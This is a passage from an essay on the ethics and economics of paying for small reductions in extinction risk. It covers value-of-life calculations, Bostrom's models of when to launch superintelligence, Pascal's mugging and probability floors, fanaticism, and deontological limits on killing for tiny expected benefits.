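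Giving even a little weight to future people would also change the answer. In one variation, Jones adds a single future generation, as large as the present one, whose members each have twice as many years ahead of them as the average American has now. This triples the loss from extinction, and the first dollar spent then reduces risk by an amount worth about $1.20.

### The price of the example measure

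Shulman and Thornley's figure of $646 billion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk comes to about $650 million for each one-in-a-million reduction. The example measure costs $50 billion, 77 times as much. It would be far too expensive for a government that counts only Americans, even if we replaced Shulman and Thornley's lesser catastrophe with extinction, valued each life more highly and applied no discount.

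| People counted | Value of a life | Annual discount rate | Value of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, if 5/9 of them would die | $7 million | 7% | $0.65 billion |
| Americans, if all of them would die | $7 million | 7% | $1.2 billion |
| Americans, if all of them would die | $11.8 million | none | $3.9 billion |
| Everyone alive | $11.8 million | 7% | $49 billion |
| Everyone alive | $11.8 million | 3% | $72 billion |
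| Everyone alive | $11.8 million | none | $97 billion |

The measure saves an expected 8,200 lives among people now alive, worth $97 billion before discounting. The 1,000 deaths it causes add $11.8 billion to its cost, at the same value per life. Subtracting the total cost leaves about $35 billion to weigh against the broken treaty, or about $10 billion with a 3% discount rate.

The United States has 4% of the world's people, so a US government that counts only its own citizens ignores 96% of the benefit. It may also ignore some of the harm. The measure saves 330 Americans in expectation, so it fails if the 1,000 people it kills are all Americans. If they are all foreigners, the government counts none of their deaths.

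Applying the American value of a statistical life to everyone is a moral decision, because that value depends on what people can afford, and average income worldwide is about a seventh of the American figure. If what people would pay for safety rises in proportion to their income, the world's population would pay only about $14 billion for the measure. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries could share the cost of measures that are too expensive for any one of them, but even a coalition of every country wouldn't fund this one if each paid only for its own citizens' safety. Somebody would have to pay the rest out of concern for other people. Americans alone could cover it if each of them gave an extra $14 a year for ten years.

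### When safety means delay

All these calculations set lives against money. The comparison is very different when reducing the risk would delay something that saves lives. About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). Suppose that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could prevent all those deaths, and that delaying it would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. A delay of about 70 minutes would then lose as many lives as the risk reduction would save in expectation. Bostrom's 2003 argument, which counts future generations, would justify a delay of a thousand years for the same reduction.

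Slower economic growth is another cost of delay. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for becoming much richer. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, describes one version in which AI greatly speeds up growth but has a 1% chance of ending the world each year. After forty years, people are about 50 times as rich, and the chance that AI has killed everyone is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. Jones found that people with logarithmic utility would take that gamble.

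On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Many economists think extra consumption loses its value faster than that. The parameter γ measures how fast the value falls. It is 1 for the logarithmic curve and higher for steeper declines. Jones finds that with γ at 2 or more, the highest risk people would accept falls sharply, to 2% or less.

When γ is 2, well-being from consumption has an upper limit. It takes the form ū − 1/c, where ū is a constant and c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Doubling consumption from today's level therefore gives half of the maximum possible gain from extra consumption. US income per person doubled over the past forty years without superintelligence, so a similar period of ordinary growth would deliver that half. Jones adds that people with such preferences should stay cautious even if AI would make them almost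 infinitely rich.

People now alive should take much larger risks if AI would also help them live longer, because extra years don't lose value the way extra goods do. If 1% of people die each year and people discount the future by another 1% a year, the rest of a person's life is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years at full value. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A gamble on halving the death rate is therefore worthwhile if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 50/67, or about 25%.

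### Bostrom's surgery patient

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill her at once, but without it she will die fairly soon anyway. In his simplest model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which means an average of about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. With x as the chance that it goes badly, launching now increases life expectancy if

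(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the cut-off would be 33%.

The simple model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's fuller models allow people to wait while researchers make AI safer. In the first of these, people die at a constant rate m₀, or 1/40 a year, until the launch, and at m₁, or 1/1,400 a year, after a successful one. Safety research reduces the risk of disaster at a continuous rate r. Life expectancy is highest if people wait until the remaining risk has fallen to

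(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If launching today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that risk falls by 5% of its level each year, the best plan under Bostrom's formula is to wait about nine years and launch when the risk is 32%. Life expectancy is then about 774 years, compared with 700 for launching at once.

| Risk from launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
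|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is very high and falls fairly slowly. If it falls quickly, a short delay is enough. If it hardly falls at all, waiting achieves little while people go on dying.

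The constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At one in 40 a year, about 205 million people now alive would die in the first year, but the actual rate of 170,000 a day gives only about 62 million. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is when it reaches 19%. With the actual death rate, waiting another year is still worthwhile until the risk is down to about 6%, although the death rate would rise during a longer delay as people now alive grew older.

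Bostrom also makes the models more realistic by discounting future years of life, letting life after superintelligence be better as well as longer, and allowing extra years to be worth less to someone who already has many. His middle settings can be applied to the simple choice between now and never, where a 3% discount rate alone lowers the cut-off from 97% to 44%. Making later life twice as good then raises it to 72%, and the declining value of extra years brings it down to 61%. These are still enormous risks, but the changes show that the 97% figure should count for little on its own.

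In another model, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after the first sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then test that system directly. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using the system widely. The best pause is shorter if the worst off get extra weight, because old and sick people have less to lose and may die waiting.

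He warns that a badly run pause could do harm. Work might move to military projects or to less cooperative countries, or a temporary ban might become permanent. For these reasons he says that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". His cut-offs show when a launch would raise the life expectancy of people now alive, and he doesn't offer them as limits on the risk a government may accept.

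### Whether living people would accept the gamble

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this disclaimer too convenient. He thinks policymakers and AI executives may treat the paper as advice to hurry, while Bostrom can always reply that he was only working out what follows from one moral view. Häggström also objects that Bostrom ignores future generations, says nothing about consent, and measures people's interests by how long and how pleasantly they live, when most people care about other things too. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000.

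In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom told critics that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers should work out what each part implies. In earlier papers, he worked out the implications of counting all future people, a view he considers even further from how governments decide.

That is a fair defence of writing the paper, but Häggström's point about preferences holds even for someone who counts only living people, because many of them want humanity to continue after they die. Shulman and Thornley include such wishes as altruistic willingness to pay, whereas Bostrom includes only people's concern for others now alive. He argues that this concern mostly cancels out, because old people want their grandchildren to be safe and young people want their grandparents to be saved. Concern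 for people not yet born does not cancel out in this way.

Even moderate concern for future generations would lead people to wait much longer. Suppose they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. In the case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, they would wait about 22 years instead of nine, which would cut the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom notes that the probability of doom in his models could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. One reader concluded that the simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option horrifying, yet anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should prefer it, since about 250 million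 survivors could continue the species.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the two have the same expected results, and that some people would object to such unequal outcomes. Awkwardly, the appeal to equality counts in favour of the outcome in which nobody survives. The distinction between killing and allowing is more promising, but it is a weaker defence for people who themselves launch a system that they think will probably kill everyone. It also relies on a principle that is not captured by adding up expected years of life.

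The last doubt is whether prices for small risks apply to large ones. Researchers usually measure the value of a statistical life using risks of around 1 in 10,000. Shulman and Thornley's package changes each American's risk by about 5.5 in 10,000, which isn't far from that. Jones's 1% is a hundred times the usual 1 in 10,000, and avoiding it at the standard price would cost people more than a year's income. Many couldn't pay that much, so scaling up the price for a small risk probably overstates what people would pay to remove a large one.

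It also understates what people would demand to accept a high risk of death. A worker may take a 1-in-10,000 chance of death for an extra $1,180, but hardly anyone would take a 90% chance at the same rate, for $10.6 million. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He adjusts for this using research in health economics, which studies choices very different from one between 40 and 1,400 years of life.

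This problem affects the example measure much less. A one-in-a-million reduction is worth $11.80 to an American at the standard price, and is smaller than the risks that researchers have studied. But they studied deaths that leave other people alive, whereas extinction would also kill a person's family and everyone else they know. People might pay more to prevent that. Shulman and Thornley note that official bodies in the United States and Britain have recommended higher values for preventing deaths from cancer than deaths from accidents, because cancer is usually a worse way to die. If Americans would pay twice the usual price to avoid extinction, the measure would be worth $7.8 billion to them, which is still less than a sixth of its cost.

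## Leaving very small probabilities out of account

Bostrom's calculation uses 10¹⁶ future lives and the person-affecting one uses 8.2 billion present lives, but both multiply those lives by the full one-in-a-million chance of saving them. Some philosophers would treat a chance that small as zero. The example measure would then have no expected benefit, and a government would have no reason to spend $50 billion or kill 1,000 people for it.

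### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom's story of "Pascal's mugging", retold in Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), shows why someone might want to ignore very small probabilities. A stranger who claims to come from the Seventh Dimension asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for ten livres and promises him a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying. But if there is even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that he isn't, ten livres buys a thousand happy days in expectation. If Pascal thinks the chance is smaller than that, the stranger can promise more days.

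Pascal has to pay if he accepts fanaticism, which *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines as follows. Take any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any sure good v, however large. There is some finite good V so large that a chance ε of V is better than v for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on value has to agree, because V only needs to exceed v/ε.

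Wilkinson gives an example about charity, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets and prevent one death for certain, or give it to research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. It therefore has the higher expected value, even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and the $2,000 would otherwise have saved a billion people.

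### From Buffon's floor to Monton's

In 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". He was responding to the St Petersburg paradox, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ if that takes n tosses. Each possible number of tosses adds a dollar to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite, but hardly anyone would pay much to play.

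Two eighteenth-century thinkers proposed specific floors. Buffon set his at 1 in 10,000, his figure for the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that danger. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men of 47 and 37, which he thought would worry nobody. Bradley Monton, a present-day defender of floors, sets his own at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance of tossing fifty tails in a row. That is 200 billion times lower than Buffon's. Monton thinks people may choose their own floors, within reason. Kosonen doubts that this works in ethics, where the question is which option is better, not which one somebody prefers.

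Monton's main argument is that life is too short. Someone who makes the same bet often enough will almost certainly average close to its expected value, but nobody lives long enough to repeat a one-in-a-quadrillion bet until they win. Wilkinson finds this reasonable for self-interested choices but thinks it is weaker in ethics, because countless people make moral decisions and some of their long shots can succeed. His reply works less well for extinction, though. On Ord's estimate, even a policy that removed this decade's entire risk would have about a 98% chance of making no difference.

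Nicholas Smith defends the weaker claim that people may ignore tiny probabilities but don't have to. He thinks every rule of rational choice needs a margin of error, because nobody can calculate with unlimited precision. On his view, since we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, we may also ignore those within some small margin, ε, of zero. Wilkinson objects that this new rule would need a margin too, which would let us ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything. Smith prefers a version in which the threshold is below the probability of the least likely outcome whenever the number of outcomes is finite, but on that version Pascal still has to pay.

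### How a floor changes the sum

In the simplest version, the decision-maker deletes every outcome with a probability below the floor, t. She then scales up the other probabilities so that they add up to one, and calculates expected value as usual:

value of an option = Σ(p × v) / Σp, counting only outcomes for which p ≥ t.

Here p is the probability of an outcome and v is its value. Pascal can now keep his money, because the sum no longer includes the thousand quadrillion days.

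Ignoring very small probabilities also means ignoring the prizes of ordinary long shots. Under Buffon's floor, a free ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million is no better than a blank piece of paper, even though it can't leave anyone worse off and might make them rich. A defender of floors can use the ignored outcomes to break ties, which makes the free ticket worth having, but she would still refuse to pay one cent for it.

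### Where the floor stops people

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying woman with a ticket that guarantees her one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. He then keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent. After 50,000 of them, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and she dies that night.

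With Buffon's floor, she accepts the first 9,205 trades, which leave her with about a 1-in-10,000 chance of surviving the night. She then refuses the next trade, which offers ten times as many years for a loss of one ten-millionth in probability. The floor therefore permits a nearly hopeless gamble, then rules out a trade that barely changes her chance of survival. With a gradual floor, which counts only the amount by which a probability exceeds 1 in 10,000, she accepts the same 9,205 trades, because each one offers so many more years.

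Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has one of three unwelcome features. A reckless theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, implies that we should make the whole series of trades. A timid theory implies that we should reject some trade however large the possible gain. The third kind of theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Floors make a theory timid in an especially abrupt way. They imply that creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the floor is no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it, even if the probabilities differ by only a few trillionths of a percent.

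### How finely to divide the outcomes

Whether an outcome falls below the floor also depends on how narrowly somebody describes it. The superforecasters' 0.13% chance of extinction this decade is above Buffon's floor, but it averages about 1 in 2.8 million for each of the decade's roughly 3,650 days, which is far below the floor. If each day counts as a separate outcome, every day's risk is ignored, and the risk of extinction over the decade is treated as zero.

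Kosonen considers treating equally good outcomes as the same outcome. This helps, but outcomes that differ even slightly in value still count as separate. If a dart can land anywhere on a board and every point has a slightly different value, each outcome has a probability of zero.

A version called tail discounting avoids this difficulty. It orders all outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two ends, except to break ties. With Buffon's floor, those ends are the worst 0.01% and the best 0.01% of the probability. Extinctions on different days are all close to the bad end, so their probabilities add up however finely they are divided. Tail discounting also ranks the free lottery ticket above the blank paper. Kosonen regards it as one of the more plausible kinds of floor, although it still has the abrupt cut-off that Beckstead and Thomas describe.

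### A thousand small measures

Suppose a government is considering a thousand measures, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction. The chance that at least one of them prevents it is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1%,

which is ten times Buffon's floor. An official who applies the floor to one measure at a time will reject all thousand. The whole set might still be a bad purchase, since at the example's rates it would cost $50 trillion and a million lives, but its benefit is clearly not zero.

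Kosonen gives a starker case, in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and there are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If enough of them fire, one will almost certainly succeed. But if each operator ignores her own tiny chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits.

The operators could instead ask what they can achieve together. But then what each operator ought to do depends on how many other systems exist, including distant ones that she can't influence. It is also unclear which measures should be grouped together. If the example measure is grouped with Shulman and Thornley's pandemic defences, the package is well above the floor, although nearly all of the benefit comes from the pandemic defences.

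Small harms add up in the same way. Kosonen imagines people at a celebration firing guns into the air above a crowd. Each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but a bullet will probably hit somebody. If the 1,000 deaths from the example measure fall at random on the world's population, each person's risk is 1 in 8.2 million. Both that risk and each person's one-in-a-million gain are below Buffon's and Condorcet's floors. An official who applied either floor person by person would therefore count the $50 billion but ignore the lives saved and lost.

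### Money pumps

People who use a floor can also make a series of choices that each look good to them but together guarantee that they lose money. Philosophers call such a series a money pump. In a simple example from Gustafsson (2022), someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and then pays to get A back.

In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) shows that floors make people vulnerable to money pumps because they violate Independence, the principle that if A is better than B, then a given chance of A is better than the same chance of B. Combining two lotteries can push a probability below the floor and reverse the ranking.

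Someone with Buffon's floor prefers a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving a million people (A) to saving 100 people for certain (B), since A saves 1,000 people in expectation. Suppose she has a ticket with a 1-in-100 chance of winning A. Her overall chance of saving a million people is 1 in 100,000, so she ignores it and pays a dollar to change the prize to B. If the ticket wins, A again has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, so she pays another dollar to change the prize back to A. Whether the ticket wins or loses, she could have had the same result without paying by keeping the original ticket.

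She could avoid this by resolving in advance to keep B, but then, if she won, she would have to refuse an option she thinks is ten times as good. Kosonen discusses several ways of escaping the pump but concludes that it still makes floors less plausible. Tail discounting is also vulnerable to the pump.

### Limiting value instead

Pascal can also keep his money by putting an upper limit on value, without ignoring any probability, however small. If no outcome can be worth more than B, a chance p of any outcome is worth at most p × B. If the limit is again 820 billion lives, a one-in-a-quadrillion chance is worth less than a thousandth of a life, whatever the stranger promises, but a one-in-a-million chance still counts in full.

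*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an intuitive reason for a limit on value. It describes a peaceful society of a hundred billion free and happy people, and suggests that no future could be good enough to justify giving up this society for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. In formal versions, value rises with total well-being, but more and more slowly, and never passes the limit.

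Putting an upper limit on value can also make people extremely cautious. Suppose N happy lives have a value of B(1 − e^(−N/B)), where B is 820 billion. Then 8.2 trillion happy lives for certain are better than a 99.99% chance of any larger number, because the value of the certain option is already within 0.005% of the limit, B.

A limit can also make the value of helping people here depend on what happens elsewhere. Wilkinson says that we shouldn't need to study ancient Egypt to decide what to do today, and Beckstead and Thomas make a similar point about distant galaxies. If 8.2 trillion happy lives exist in other galaxies, the formula allows only about 37 million lives' worth of extra value. The example measure would then be worth at most 37 lives, fewer than the 1,000 it costs. Without those distant lives, the same measure could be worth up to 820,000.

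### The case for fanaticism and its cost

Wilkinson thinks these problems are worse than fanaticism. He also distrusts the feeling that fanaticism is absurd, because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when a fingerprint match had a 1-in-100 chance of being false as when the chance was one in a million. In another, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

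He also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept one of two odd results. Either multiplying every payoff in two gambles by the same amount can change their ranking, or the ranking can depend on absurdly small differences in probability. A limit on value leads to the first result, and a floor on probability leads to the second.

But fanaticism also has strange consequences. In a St Petersburg game that pays in happy lives, playing is better than any prize the game can give, so a winner would always give up her prize to play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanaticism produces games like this even without the assumption that people should maximise expected value. They also show that, on weak assumptions, a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. This undermines the long-run view, because any increase in the chance of eternal life in heaven, however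 small, would outweigh Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives.

Every theory has some consequence of this kind, so a bizarre result in an imaginary case isn't enough to refute a theory. Doubts about acting on a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ also give us little reason to ignore a chance of one in a million.

### Seat belts and extinction

Greaves and MacAskill point out that people often act on one-in-a-million chances. Driving 500 miles or cycling 35 miles carries about that risk of death, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a seat belt or a helmet.

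Putting on a seat belt takes only a second or two, however, while fanaticism is about how much we should give up. The comparison also depends on the choice of 500 miles. The risk over a single mile is about 1 in 500 million, and a driver who ignored risks of that size one mile at a time would never wear a belt. Over a lifetime, though, an American's chance of dying on the road is roughly 1 in 100, so it makes more sense to think of wearing a seat belt as a habit that reduces a large risk. A driver can choose that habit for all her future journeys, but a single donor can't decide humanity's whole spending on existential risk.

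If everyone alive shared the cost of the example measure equally, each person would pay about $6 to lower their risk of death by one in a million. Many people would pay that for a safety device that did the same on a long drive. But if everyone bought such a device and their risks were independent, the devices would almost certainly save between 7,900 and 8,500 people. The example measure would save the same number in expectation, but it would almost certainly save nobody. Someone could reasonably value it less for that reason without ignoring small probabilities altogether.

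Many proposals to reduce existential risk have a better chance of success than this. Shulman and Thornley expect their package to reduce the risk by at least ten times Buffon's floor. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower existential risk by about 1 in 100,000, which is below Buffon's floor but above Condorcet's. At that rate, a $10 donation would lower the risk by 1 in 10 trillion, and Monton's floor would exclude only donations of less than about five cents.

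The probability of a vast future may be much smaller than the probability of preventing a catastrophe. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) finds that, on some plausible assumptions, the case for longtermism depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen argues that ignoring probabilities below some threshold doesn't undermine longtermism, although she thinks it may affect which projects longtermists should support.

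### The example measure under a floor

The three proposed floors give these results for the example measure.

| Event | Probability | Buffon (1 in 10,000) | Condorcet (1 in 144,768) | Monton (1 in 2 quadrillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction this decade, on the superforecasters' figure | 0.13% | counts | counts | counts |
| The measure prevents extinction | 1 in a million | ignored | ignored | counts |
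| The measure saves a secure billion years, if such a future is 0.1% likely | 1 in a billion | ignored | ignored | counts |

Tail discounting uses the first row. With Buffon's floor, it ignores the worst outcomes up to a combined probability of 0.01%. That leaves about a 0.12% chance of extinction, which the measure still lowers by the full one in a million. A floor on the chance of making a difference uses the second row instead, and under either of the older floors the measure is worthless.

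A government could therefore use a floor to reject the measure only if it set the floor above one in a million and judged each measure by its own chance of making a difference. The same rule would lead it to ignore new dangers, such as a one-in-a-million chance that breaking the treaty would cause a war that ended humanity. It could also license a thousand experiments, one after another, each with the same chance of disaster, and never count the total risk of about 1 in 1,000.

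## Rights that a small risk reduction cannot outweigh

A government may count a one-in-a-million chance at its full expected value and still refuse to kill 1,000 people for it. Among people now alive, the example measure saves 8,200 lives in expectation and kills 1,000, for an apparent net gain of 7,200. Deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, reject this subtraction. They hold that each of the 1,000 has a right not to be killed, and that a benefit to other people doesn't simply cancel that right.

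### Killing, failing to save, and asking

Most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient and use his organs to save three others, but that a lifeguard who can't reach everyone may leave one swimmer to drown to save three. *Deontology, the paralysis argument, and altruistic longtermism* uses a similar pair of cases to explain the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that the moral reasons against harming people are stronger than those against letting similar harms happen. The government would be allowing harm if it paid for the example measure by cutting medical care and so failed to save some patients, but it would be doing harm if it bombed a laboratory and the blast killed the neighbours.

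The essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* objects that this distinction doesn't matter in the right way to the victims. Someone who dies in an air strike loses as much as someone who dies in a pandemic. One commenter replied that a rule against harming protects people from anyone who might create a crisis and then "solve" it by sacrificing others. This reply defends the rule as useful rather than right in itself, but it is a good reason to apply the rule to governments, which could easily claim a one-in-a-million danger.

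Imposing a burden on people is also different from asking them to accept it. In *Staking Our Future*, the philosopher Mogensen distinguishes side-constraints, which limit what we may do to others, from prerogatives, which allow us to give our own interests extra weight. A woman's prerogative allows her to refuse to join a dangerous vaccine trial. If she understands the danger and joins anyway, the researchers haven't violated a constraint, even if she dies. So 1,000 deaths among informed volunteers may be acceptable even when the same number among bystanders would not be. Taxpayers can't refuse to pay their share of the $50 billion, but few people think taxing someone is nearly as serious as killing them.

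### Large claims against many tiny ones

Some philosophers also object to adding up small benefits to different people. Mogensen retells a case from T. M. Scanlon in which Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Many people think we should free him no matter how many viewers this would annoy.

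Curran's *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025) gives two reasons for refusing to add up complaints like the viewers'. Nobody experiences the total annoyance, so no viewer has a complaint as serious as Jones's. Weighing trivial complaints against Jones's may also be disrespectful to him.

A fully non-aggregative theory compares people's complaints one pair at a time and gives priority to whoever has the strongest. The best-known example is contractualism, which requires us to be able to justify our actions to each person they affect. Limited aggregation adds complaints together only if they are serious enough compared with the strongest one. On this view, saving ten people from quadriplegia can outweigh saving one from death, but sparing any number of football fans an interruption to a televised match cannot outweigh saving Jones from painful electric shocks.

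Curran applies these theories to a philanthropist called Arthur. Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or he can fund AI security research that will halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment. But it raises each person's chance of survival by only one in two million, while the treatment makes each patient's survival almost certain.

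Curran uses a test based on Alex Voorhoeve's work to decide whether such small complaints count. A small complaint can count against a large one only if the person who has it could permissibly refuse the small harm even when accepting it would spare someone else the large one. She imagines Harry, who sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road. Crossing would give him a tiny chance of being hit by a car, but he would be wrong not to help. By the same reasoning, Arthur should ignore the 100 million tiny complaints and treat the patients.

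The example measure is very similar to Arthur's case. Suppose the 1,000 victims all live beside the target of a military strike. They would almost certainly have survived without it, and they are killed to raise everyone else's chance of survival by one in a million. If Arthur may not even leave ten patients to die for benefits this small, a government surely may not kill 1,000 people for them.

This reasoning is weaker when the reduction in risk is larger. Shulman and Thornley's package would lower each American's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800. Harry might be entitled to stay on his side of the road if crossing it carried a risk that large, so complaints of this size could pass Curran's test.

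### When nobody knows who will die

If the 1,000 deaths were instead spread at random across the world's population, everyone's chance of surviving the decade would still rise, by about 0.88 in a million. If we judge by people's prospects before the event, nobody would have a complaint about the deaths, though people might still object to the cost or the broken treaty.

*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a summary of a paper by Kacper Kowalczyk, challenges constraints on killing with a simpler case. Deontologists say we shouldn't push one person off a footbridge to stop a train from killing two others. But suppose all three people are inside suitcases, and nobody knows which of them is on the bridge. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge raises each person's chance of survival from one third to two thirds, so all three have reason to want it pushed.

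Still, it seems wrong that a government could make a measure acceptable by not finding out whom it will kill. Some deontologists therefore judge an action by the complaints of the people it turns out to harm. On this view, the example measure fails even if its victims are random, because it is certain to kill 1,000 people and almost certain to save nobody. But Curran notes that this approach can reject an option that improves everyone's prospects.

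The approaches also differ on ordinary public health. Mogensen finds it extremely implausible that we should save one identified patient rather than vaccinate a whole population, no matter how many lives the vaccine would save. Suppose a vaccine would remove an independent one-in-a-million risk of death from everyone alive. Comparing people's prospects one pair at a time would still favor saving the single patient. Judging after the event could favor the vaccine, which would almost certainly save thousands of people, and still rule out the example measure.

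Curran defends this difference. If Arthur funds the research, he can't tell the ten patients that he expected other people to die had he treated them instead, because he was almost certain that nobody else would die. In her view, an expected number of lives isn't morally important in itself.

One way to defend the research is to decide first which complaints are serious enough to count, and then discount them by their probability. The 100 million possible deaths would then count, and together they would outweigh the patients' complaints. But Curran points out that the same procedure would forbid a flight path that saved many passengers a lot of time if it created even a tiny risk of a plane falling on the only inhabitant of a remote island.

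Greaves and MacAskill reply in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that refusing to add up tiny benefits would rule out some real duties. During the Second World War, one more British soldier made very little difference to any other person's prospects, but some people still had a duty to fight. They say the same about voting, joining an important protest and reducing one's carbon footprint. They concede that none of these examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, which is the choice Arthur faces.

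In a working paper on the same conflict, Heikkinen thinks that longtermists would do better to argue against these limits on aggregation than to try to accommodate them. Curran admits that her result could also rule out many current measures against natural disasters, and she doesn't treat it as a simple victory over longtermism. She suggests that perhaps no moral theory can consistently protect people like Jones and also let us attend to catastrophic risks.

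### How much good would justify killing

Few deontologists would let humanity die out to avoid killing one innocent person. Threshold deontology, also called moderate deontology, holds that a constraint applies until breaking it would do enough good. On this view, killing one person to save three is wrong, but killing one to save billions may be permissible.

Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives saved for each person killed. Whether the example measure reaches it depends on what we count.

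| What we count | Lives saved per person killed |
|---|---|
| People now alive, in the most likely outcome | 0 |
| People now alive, in expectation | 8.2 |
| People now alive, if the measure does prevent extinction | 8.2 million |
| Bostrom's future lives, in expectation | 10 million |

A constraint against killing that gives way when enough lives are at stake has almost no force if we accept Bostrom's figures. He counts 10¹⁶ future lives, so a one-in-ten-trillion chance of saving them is worth 1,000 lives in expectation, enough to justify killing someone. To avoid this, a threshold deontologist must either reject Bostrom's figures or also require a reasonable chance of success.

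A common objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. If saving 999 people isn't enough to justify killing one, it is hard to see why saving 1,000 would be. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (Hurd, 2018) describes Larry Alexander's complaint that deontologists add thresholds only to escape devastating counterexamples, and that nothing else in their theory supports them.

Cook, in a thesis defending moderate deontology, proposes setting thresholds by a democratic appeal to people's common moral intuitions. This could produce a range that most people accept, such as between ten and a million lives. A range is enough for many decisions. For example, a measure that saves 8.2 people for each one it kills falls below this range. Cook's proposal doesn't answer Alexander's deeper complaint, since people's agreement on a number doesn't explain why a right should give way at that number.

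Another response is to treat the constraint as a heavy weight on harm, so that the threshold is the point where the benefits outweigh the weighted harm. The exact weight is still a matter of judgement, but so is the value that governments place on a statistical life. But someone who only puts extra weight on killing may no longer believe in rights in the usual sense. Cook considers a similar worry, that moderate deontology is really a kind of pluralism, and argues that it is still deontological.

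### Walzer's supreme emergency

The political philosopher Michael Walzer proposed a threshold that also depends on how close the danger is. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, he asked whether Britain could justify bombing German cities in the early 1940s, when it feared defeat by the Nazis. Deliberately attacking civilians violates one of the most basic rules of war. Walzer argued, with some hesitation, that a country may break this rule in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind.

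According to *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, the supreme emergency exemption applies only if the state is a victim of aggression and is about to lose the war, and defeat would have catastrophic consequences, such as extreme and widespread violations of basic human rights. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, adds that the attacks must be necessary to avoid defeat. Lund defends the exemption as narrow, although critics think it conflicts with Walzer's own objections to utilitarianism and terrorism.

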